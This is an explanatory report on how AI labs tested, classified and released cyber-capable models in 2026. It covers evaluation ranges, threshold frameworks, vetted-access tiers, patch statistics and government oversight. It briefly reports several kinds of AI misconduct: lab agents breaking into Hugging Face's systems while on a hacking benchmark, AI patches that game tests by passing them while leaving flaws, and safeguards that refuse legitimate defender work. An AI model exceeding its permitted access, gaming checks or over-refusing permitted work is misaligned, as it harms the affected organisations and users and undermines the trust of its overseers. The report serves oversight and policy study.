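A cyber range is a simulated network where a model must chain many steps together. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from initial scouting to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It could not finish Cooling Tower, a second range that focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of that range, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

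Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that any lab can rerun on a new model. Some test knowledge with multiple-choice questions, some set practical tasks, and some measure how a model responds to harmful requests. In red-team exercises, security experts try to get dangerous help out of the model and follow up on whatever looks promising. They can find abilities that nobody thought to test for, but two teams will not try the same things.

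The fifth kind is a controlled trial with people. Researchers give one group the model and another group only ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare how well the two groups do. This is the most direct way to measure uplift, on which most of the thresholds depend. Labs seldom publish these trials. The Frontier Model Forum lists more than 40 public documents on testing models for offensive cyber risks, and only two include an uplift study. Both are from 2024 and about Meta's models. The list is not complete, but it suggests that labs usually infer how much a model would help a beginner from what the model can do alone.

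### Why scores from different labs are hard to compare

A model's score depends heavily on what the testers give it. They usually provide hacking tools and software that lets the model run commands and try again, to find the most it can do. There is no standard set of tools, so a better score may come from a better toolkit. Testers must also choose between a version that refuses harmful requests and one with its safeguards relaxed. For instance, the results OpenAI published for its Astra model in September 2026 reflect the access that approved security workers get, not the version for ordinary users.

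How capable a model appears also depends on how much a lab spends on testing. UK AISI let each model process up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt on its cyber ranges, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. A lab that stopped at 10 million tokens would have reported weaker performance.

Even a single institute can report different scores for the same model. In UK AISI's April 2026 evaluation, Mythos Preview had a 73 per cent success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. Weeks later, ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported new figures from the institute of 71.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. The 2.8-point gap between the two models is smaller than the 4.4-point gap between Mythos Preview's own two scores, so these figures are weak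 grounds for calling either model the better hacker.

The model may change too. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. A threshold assessment from early April would have applied to a noticeably weaker model with the same name.

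Old tests also stop working. One reason is contamination, when a model has seen a test's answers in its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case from ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra failed to exploit a 2023 flaw that the testers gave it. It then recalled a different flaw from 2024, worked out an attack from that and took control of the program. Astra got full marks, but OpenAI warns that contamination may have inflated the result. OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.

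The other reason is saturation, which happens when models score too high for a test to separate them. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench even at the lowest effort setting. OpenAI has also retired the internal capture-the-flag tasks and the public benchmark it used to decide whether a model was High, because recent models had saturated both. Scoring can also be unreliable. OpenAI found that the public grader for another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, often failed to identify which flaw a model had actually triggered, so it added an AI agent to check. This probably made OpenAI's results more accurate, but a lab that still uses the public grader cannot compare its scores with OpenAI's.

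Labs often do not run the same tests. The Forum lists nine cyber benchmarks that its members have cited, but only two appear in more than one company's documents. Three of the six companies cited Cybench, and three cited SWE-bench Verified.

The tests also make models look more capable than they would in real attacks. UK AISI's ranges had no defenders watching the network and none of the usual defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. It plans to build ranges with active monitoring and with people or software responding to the attack.

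For now, the fairest comparisons come from an outside tester that runs the same tests on every company's models, and they are good enough to show the general direction. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports UK AISI's November 2025 estimate that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February, UK AISI had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that pace, but it is unclear whether they began a new trend or were a one-off jump.

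### One model under six thresholds

Mythos Preview is a useful test of the frameworks because much of the evidence about it is public. Anthropic's researchers reported the OpenBSD flaw and the Firefox exploits, and in UK AISI's tests the model found and exploited flaws by itself. UK AISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone gives it network access. A company judging its own model would also have private evidence, so these results support only a provisional verdict under each framework.

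OpenAI's High threshold is the easiest to apply. A model meets it by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations, and Mythos Preview does this. Both ways to reach Critical involve hardened targets, which UK AISI did not test. High also fits how OpenAI has classified its own models, since GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview in UK AISI's tests and OpenAI placed no model above High before Astra.

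The same evidence could put Mythos Preview at Critical under Microsoft's framework. A model can reach that threshold in either of two ways, and the first requires only "meaningful uplift" to a low-skilled person in finding and exploiting major flaws, with no mention of hardened targets. Anthropic's researchers found the OpenBSD flaw with a short prompt that a beginner could have typed. But they were experts who knew how to check the model's findings, and a beginner might not have been able to tell a real flaw from a false alarm. A controlled trial could settle whether the uplift is meaningful.

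Amazon's assessment of a model could change even if the model stayed the same, because its threshold is "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research and tools. Mythos Preview probably met this threshold when Anthropic announced it, since no public tool came close. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched later, matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they are right and GPT-5.5 counts as a publicly available tool, Mythos Preview no longer offers much uplift beyond it, and could fall below Amazon's threshold by summer despite having met it in April.

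Meta's first threshold gives a clearer answer because it describes a protected network, for example one that is fully patched and requires a second check at login. Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones does not meet this threshold because that network is vulnerable and has no defenders. The second threshold is harder to apply. Defenders had missed the OpenBSD flaw for 27 years, so the model found it before they did. But the flaw lets an attacker crash a machine, which may not be "critical", and the Firefox experiment started from flaws that the researchers supplied. The published results do not cover Meta's third threshold, which concerns scams.

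The model probably met Anthropic's old threshold because of the zero-days, although nobody had tested whether it could run an intrusion that was hard to detect. Test results cannot establish whether it met Google DeepMind's threshold, which depends on whether a model adds expected harm "at severe scale". Judging that would require estimates of how many attackers will get the model, what they will do with it and how fast defenders will patch. It also depends on the release plan, because a model that only 50 trusted organisations can use adds less expected harm than the same model on open sale.

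Mythos Preview is High under OpenAI's framework, perhaps Critical under Microsoft's, below the first threshold in Meta's, and impossible to place in Google DeepMind's. Six companies could reach different decisions from the same results while following their own rules.

### OpenAI's finding that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached Critical, its highest threshold for cyber abilities. OpenAI therefore paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

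On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold. Part of the evidence came from the new version of ExploitBench, which contained 20 recent, severe flaws in V8. Astra took control of the program far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days that the testers had not known about.

The most direct evidence came from two long experiments on real software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of a web browser and ran its own code on the computer. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which it did successfully after another 12 hours. In the other experiment,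 Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reached a more guarded conclusion. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found a zero-day in a widely used database that let it run commands on the server. But it solved none of the challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra exploited a common browser only when the sandbox, which keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer, was switched off.

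The two accounts may not conflict, because a browser that OpenAI calls "hardened" may not be "fully hardened" by Irregular's standard. Neither company defines the word precisely enough to tell. A model can reach Critical in either of two ways. One requires zero-day exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's two long experiments covered only one browser and one operating system. The other requires a new kind of end-to-end attack on hardened targets, but doesn't specify how many. A lab that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have cited Irregular's result and called Astra a very strong High. OpenAI chose the stricter reading. That was probably right, because Astra needed only 12 more hours to get past the protections missing from the first copy of the browser.

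### What followed from the finding

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Without this rule, a lab could assume that such a model was safe as long as it was unreleased. OpenAI had reason to doubt that assumption after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, earlier in the summer. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and Astra was not involved.

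OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from trial and reward. The company held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It attributes the slowdown to both the Hugging Face break-in and the early results on Astra, so the threshold was not the only cause. The new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

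OpenAI also trained Astra to resist misuse. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, with tighter limits on the most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could mistakenly slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

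The threshold therefore changed how OpenAI developed and released Astra, but it did not prevent the release. Whether the release was safe depends on how well the safeguards work, and OpenAI made that judgement itself while having a commercial interest in selling the model.

### Outside assessments and the case for judgement

Outsiders have criticised the frameworks' wording for some time. The Future of Life Institute's complaint about missing numbers applies to every cyber threshold in the table above. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It warned that a model might help human hackers enormously before it automated anything, and that OpenAI had not made clear how much assurance its safeguards must provide. Astra reached the Critical threshold less than 17 months after OpenAI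 published the 2025 version.

According to the same critique, cyber misuse is fairly low-stakes for models that a company runs on its own servers, because people would probably notice small incidents first and the company could withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for clumsy attackers but weaker for someone who quietly collects zero-days, since they would still have them after the model was withdrawn.

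Other reviewers compare the policies without grading them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such a policy and describes what the policies have in common. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* follows one company's policy over time. It notes that Anthropic's first version included a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Reviews like these can establish whether a policy has a threshold or has dropped a promise, but not whether a lab applied its threshold correctly to a particular model, because much of the evidence is private.

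The labs have reasons for not using fixed pass marks. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a single test will rarely show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and that nobody yet knows which combination of tests would. Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will matter, so it wants developers to make a strong argument that their models are safe, using the best evidence available at the time. It admits that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

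Recent examples support the case against fixed pass marks. If OpenAI had set a pass mark of 75 per cent on the capture-the-flag exercise in 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have reached it that November, months before the company treated any model as High. With a pass mark on ExploitBench, Astra would have received credit for remembering old flaws. Governments also struggle with tests that become outdated or leak, and the American government keeps its own cyber benchmark classified.

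Labs should still define their terms clearly, even though pass marks are weak. A lab could say which protections make a system "hardened", as Meta partly does, or how much better beginners must do in a controlled trial before the uplift is "significant". The Forum itself suggests that its members may need to agree on what "significant" uplift and "state of the art" security mean. They could do this without making each other any promises about release dates, and it would let each lab understand what another means when it calls a model dangerous.

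## How have the labs released their cyber-capable models?

By autumn 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all releasing cyber-capable models in much the same way, though they disagree about when a model's hacking ability becomes dangerous. The public gets a version that blocks risky security work, and vetted users get one that blocks less of it. The labs differ most in who can apply. OpenAI considers individuals for both of its tiers, Anthropic considers them only for the lowest of its three, and Google runs its programme for organisations.

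### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI moved first, launching Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 alongside a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, according to TestingCatalog. The programme initially checked users' identities automatically. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company then added tiers for people who could also show they worked in cyber defence. In April, SecurityBrief US reported that OpenAI was opening the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work.

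Trusted Access later became part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider set of security tools and services. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) set out two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders, who look for flaws, study malware and respond to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission, and it includes models OpenAI trained for this work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

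The tiers differ in which safeguards they relax. Filters screen users' requests, and the model itself is trained to refuse some of them. Blue removes the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the model's own refusals. Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses far fewer requests. OpenAI compared them on a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them for ordinary users and 2.0 per cent for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent. The previous cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3 per cent, and security researchers had complained about it.

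The test behind the 2.0 per cent figure leaves out the everyday work that Blue is for, so the figure does not show that Blue is useless to defenders. The special training seems to have changed which tasks the model would attempt more than how well it could do them. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes partly to shorter reports.

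Applicants show a government-issued identity document and explain how they plan to use the model. OpenAI's contract with companies allows only their own staff to use the model, for defensive and authorised work, and requires them to report any change in the information they gave. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund, at its sole discretion. If misuse of a customer's account leads a third party to sue OpenAI, the customer pays, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. A large bank can accept that risk much more easily than a testing firm with two employees. Government customers sign extra terms that forbid offensive operations.

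OpenAI monitors the accounts, and since September it has required individual members to log in with a hardware key, a small device, so that a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in. Approved security companies can also build the models into products for their clients, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

Even vetted users may have to wait for the newest model. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber in November, it gave access to a small group of Red customers and planned to add the rest over the following weeks. OpenAI says the model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). Astra had already reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, so a short wait within the strictest tier is a modest precaution.

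### Anthropic's pairs of models

Anthropic began with a much smaller group, offering Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, from more than 15 countries. The company picked organisations for which losing control of their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

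A week later Anthropic began releasing its models in pairs. It put Claude Fable 5 on general release and offered Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When someone asked Fable 5 for high-risk security help, the system sent the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Anthropic was being deliberately conservative and that it expected to divert some legitimate requests too.

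The company soon relaxed this restriction. By September, Fable 5.1 could look for software flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026). It still handed over requests to write exploits, scan compiled programs or do penetration testing, in which testers try, with permission, to break into a system.

On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and began moving the Glasswing partners into the highest.

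| Tier | What approved users may do | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Respond to attacks, analyse malware, check whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Run authorised break-in tests, write exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews |
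| Specialized Access | Test critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None, because the US government helps review each application |

Anthropic asks for stronger proof of purpose at each tier. Applicants for Defense Access describe their security work. Testing firms that want Red Team Access are asked for evidence that Anthropic can check independently, such as a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm without such a credit can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can produce a recent report or client reference. A firm that wants to use the model on its clients' systems needs a second approval.

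All three tiers forbid denial-of-service attacks, extortion and the mass destruction of data, among other things. Automated systems flag suspicious use, and by default Anthropic's staff can review the flagged activity. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the extra access until it is back within the limit. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days.

Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a case in which Claude blocked a researcher one morning and Anthropic approved them that afternoon. This was in the programme's first weeks, before the harder tiers existed.

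Anthropic also lets customers benefit from a Mythos model without using it directly. In August, it put Claude Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers cannot prompt the model, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. This makes wide access much safer, though a list of flaws is still useful to an attacker. Anthropic says the product is for code the customer owns, but that is probably hard to enforce for open-source software, which anyone can copy and scan.

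### Google's Fairwind Program and the other labs

Google started with a cheaper model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, built on its smaller Flash line. Google DeepMind (2026) announced it in July for governments and trusted partners, who would use it through CodeMender, an agent that writes and tests patches. Google followed six weeks later with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and the Fairwind Program. Its developers told The Hacker News that they had prioritized fixing flaws over exploiting them. This suits defenders with large codebases, who need to scan their code often and fix the flaws they find.

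Google gives governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms access to its cyber-capable models first. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports more than 650 partners at launch. Other Google Cloud customers can use CodeMender with public models.

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each organisation's security history and ethical record. Partners may use the model for defence or academic research, including tasks such as analysing malware and simulating attacks. They can give access only to their own security teams, and cannot share or resell it. Google makes each partner responsible for tracking what its employees do with the model. Google has published much less than OpenAI and Anthropic about how it would withdraw access.

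By November, Google's approach had become more like its rivals'. According to Shao, the company was offering vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon, one of its most capable models, without the cyber safeguards.

Microsoft and Amazon act mostly as distributors. Both were launch partners in Glasswing, and both sell access to Claude models through their cloud services, as Google does. This gives them some influence over who gets access. For example, Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support human review of flagged conversations, so Anthropic offers its verification programme there only to organisations that it has exempted from data retention. By August, TechRadar had also reported in a headline that Microsoft had introduced its first "agent-powered cybersecurity model". Meta and xAI were not among Glasswing's launch partners, and neither appears to have announced its own vetted access programme.

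### Did the labs act together?

The releases came close together, as the table shows.

| Date in 2026 | Lab | Release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | Trusted Access for Cyber, with GPT-5.3-Codex | TestingCatalog |
| 7 April | Anthropic | Mythos Preview for Glasswing partners | Anthropic |
| 14 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers | TestingCatalog |
| By 9 June | OpenAI | A GPT-5.5 model with fewer safeguards for vetted users | Axios |
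| 9 June | Anthropic | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for existing partners | Axios |
| 21 July | Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber announced as a limited pilot | Google DeepMind |
| 10 August | OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Cyber, with the Blue and Red tiers | OpenAI |
| About 2 September | Anthropic | Fable 5.1 for the public, Mythos 5.1 for vetted users | The Hacker News |
| 2 September | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and the Fairwind Program | Flynn |
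| 3 September | OpenAI | Astra for the public, with its strongest cyber abilities restricted | OpenAI |
| 6 October | Anthropic | Three-tier verification programme | Anthropic |
| 5 November | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber for selected Red customers | Shao |
| November | Anthropic | Fable 5.2 for the public, Mythos 5.2 for vetted users | Anthropic |

The release dates suggest competition more than agreement. OpenAI was vetting security workers two months before Glasswing, so it did not copy the basic idea from Anthropic. GPT-5.4-Cyber followed Mythos Preview by a week, which is too short to train a model and design a programme in response, but long enough to bring an announcement forward. According to a late-April TechCrunch headline quoted by AppSec Santa, OpenAI restricted its own cyber model "after dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos". Companies that had agreed on a common approach would be unlikely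 to criticise each other for it in public.

In early September, all three labs launched something within about 48 hours. This timing looks more suspicious, but rivals often bunch their announcements so that nobody else gets all the attention, and the three launches had little in common. Google introduced a cheap specialist model to organisations, while OpenAI put its most capable general model on sale to everyone.

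The labs could also have arrived at similar designs because they faced the same problem and talked to the same people. "Blue" and "red" teams are long-standing security terms for defenders and authorised attackers, so it is unsurprising that Anthropic's Defense and Red Team tiers resemble OpenAI's Blue and Red. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks belong to both Glasswing and Fairwind, and could tell each lab what worked at the other. SecurityBrief UK reported that OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and UK AISI, and UK AISI had Mythos Preview that same month. Google joined Glasswing at its launch, five months before launching Fairwind, and could have learned a lot about Anthropic's approach as a customer.

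The labs' access terms differ in places where a common rule would have been easy to write. Anthropic caps the number of users in its upper tiers and excludes individuals from them, while OpenAI accepts individuals in both of its tiers. The US government helps review applicants for only one of Anthropic's tiers. The labs most likely designed their programmes separately while watching each other closely.

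Launch dates cannot show whether the labs coordinated or acted independently, because both explanations predict similar dates. Messages or minutes from before a launch could settle the question if they showed two labs agreeing on a date or a list of eligible customers. So could proof that a lab held back a finished model, to its own disadvantage, until a competitor was ready. Draft plans written before the labs had any contact would suggest that they acted independently, as would a case in which one lab loosened its terms and its rivals learned of it from the news. Almost all of this evidence would be inside the companies, where a court or regulator could demand it but the public cannot.

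### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on results. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software, with a ledger that holds a coded fingerprint of each finding that Anthropic has reported to maintainers or plans to report. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but it lets anyone confirm later that Anthropic has not changed its description. On 2 November the dashboard showed:

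- 37,966 candidate flaws
- 6,376 that outside security firms had reviewed, of which they confirmed 6,009 as real
- 5,087 that Anthropic or the firms had reported to maintainers, across 680 projects
- 3,635 reports to which maintainers had responded
- 629 flaws that maintainers had patched

The security company VulnCheck read the same ledger much less favourably. It counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's total had grown by nearly 12,000 findings since September, while the ledger recorded only 15 more fixes.

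KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site, compared VulnCheck's review with the dashboard and concluded that the criticism is partly right and partly misreads the figures. The gap between the ledger's 217 fixes and the dashboard's 629 probably exists because the ledger reveals a flaw's details only after a waiting period, while the dashboard counts every patch Anthropic knows about. VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, but maintainers have never seen most of those findings and so could not have fixed them.

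A fairer measure is the share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched, which was 12 per cent in November. On 22 May it was 6 per cent, or 97 of 1,596 flaws, according to dashboard figures preserved in a message on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026), a security project. The share doubled even though Anthropic had reported three times as many flaws. The other flaws reported by November still had no known patch, and some of those reports were months old.

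VulnCheck's criticism of quality is better supported. Anthropic's headline accuracy of 94.2 per cent covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that review, and warns that these may include false alarms. The 94.2 per cent also includes real bugs that maintainers do not plan to fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November because many reported findings were duplicates of Anthropic's other findings. Duplicate reports make more work for volunteer maintainers, and VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates in all.

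Anthropic agrees that checking is the bottleneck. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it blames a shortage of people to validate findings and offers free scans to projects that ask for them. VulnCheck objects that this shifts the checking to maintainers. It notes that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, determined that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. This is only one project, but maintainers who have to reject more than half of the reports may soon leave the scheme.

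The ledger leaves out flaws that Glasswing's partners find in their own products. Anthropic said they had found more than 10,000 serious ones by June. In its first update on the project, Anthropic cited a Palo Alto Networks release with over five times the usual number of patches. CyberScoop reported that customers had used Claude Security, which then ran on a public Opus model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Companies can fix their own code much faster than volunteers can fix flaws reported by outsiders, because companies have paid staff and can decide what to work on.

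Outsiders mostly cannot check these private results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found "something fishy" in Anthropic's early figures because almost none of the flaws had been patched. He also called the company's refusal to release details a big problem. The dashboard has since partly addressed that complaint for open-source software, because anyone can check a published finding against its fingerprint.

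OpenAI sends maintainers patches as well as reports. In its Patch the Planet project, experts from the security firm Trail of Bits check the findings and test the patches. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 1,885 issues in 65 open-source projects and 661 patches, of which maintainers accepted 458, or 69 per cent. The accepted patches equal about 24 per cent of the issues, roughly twice Anthropic's share, which suggests that sending a tested patch helps. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counts accepted patches while Anthropic counts released ones, and OpenAI works with a tenth as many projects.

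Shao reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious zero-days in Firefox and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. They had earlier used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and Google fixed the one that OpenAI describes in detail. Until the 588 new Linux flaws are patched, a leak of the list would be dangerous, because attackers could use it to take full control of many machines on which they already had an ordinary account.

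AI-written patches do not yet fully solve the problem either. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave six serious, complicated flaws to the vetted versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Both models rarely closed every route to a flaw without breaking something else. They often blocked only some of the routes, or added a guard that passed the tests but left the cause in place. The researchers chose hard cases and older models, so the result is weak evidence about simple bugs. It explains why Trail of Bits has people check patches before maintainers see them, and it means that a count of patches overstates the number of flaws fixed.

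### Who gets left out

Private companies now decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that selective access lets the labs make money from models they consider too risky to sell openly. A security firm with early access can find flaws and build products that its competitors cannot. Nobody has shown that a lab favoured a customer or business partner, but rejected applicants have no independent body to appeal to. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that such projects might eventually belong with an independent third party.

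Small defenders were at a clear disadvantage in April, when Anthropic gave access mainly to organisations whose software millions of people use. Price is now less of an obstacle. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens once users' credits ran out, and Mythos 5.2 starts at $8. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Anthropic's open-source security fund offers $35 million in credits. Google funds 35 cyber clinics, which have given hands-on help to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and utilities.

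The remaining barriers are mostly about staff. Anthropic's Red Team Access requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. There is a good case for these rules because they make it harder for a thief to get at a dangerous model. They also mean that a lone researcher who writes exploits for a living can get permission from OpenAI but not from Anthropic. A water utility with one computer technician may benefit less from a subsidised account than from a visit by a cybersecurity clinic, since somebody still has to read the results and install the patches.

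Foreign organisations have had access from early on, but their access has been less certain. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among the new members. For the verification programme, Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could force the applicant to hand over access, so a company can meet every technical requirement and still be refused because of the country it works in. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

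Defenders can also lose access suddenly, even if they have broken no rules. In June, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone after a White House directive banned foreign nationals from using them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described the frustration among security firms. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations first. A defender that relies on one restricted model therefore needs a second supplier.

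Others have access, but the model refuses their requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models in August. Refusals especially hurt honest users because they work under their own names and do not look for jailbreaks. Anthropic still warns approved users that its safeguards may block some permitted work.

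Applicants who want access to more than one lab's models must be vetted by each lab separately. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for identity documents, company details and an account of the applicant's security work, and Google runs its own background checks. None of their published terms lets an applicant reuse another lab's approval. At Anthropic, approval for one of a company's accounts does not extend to its other accounts. A large firm can assign someone to the paperwork, but a volunteer maintainer may apply to only one lab.

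A shared identity check would save applicants time and help the labs catch anyone who gives each of them a different story. It would also make mistakes more harmful. A researcher whom Anthropic wrongly refuses can still apply to OpenAI, but if the labs also shared their decisions, one error could shut that researcher out of all three programmes.

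## How do governments shape these releases?

A security team approved by all three labs can still lose access to a model if the US government intervenes. In 2026, the government objected to Anthropic's plan to share Mythos Preview more widely, forced the company to withdraw two later models, and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It did all this before it had finished its own procedure for reviewing new models.

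In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. It cited national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. Anthropic announced about 150 new members in June, so the objection seems to have only delayed the expansion.

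### Voluntary testing by CAISI and UK AISI

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the American government test their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that CAISI can examine models before and after release.

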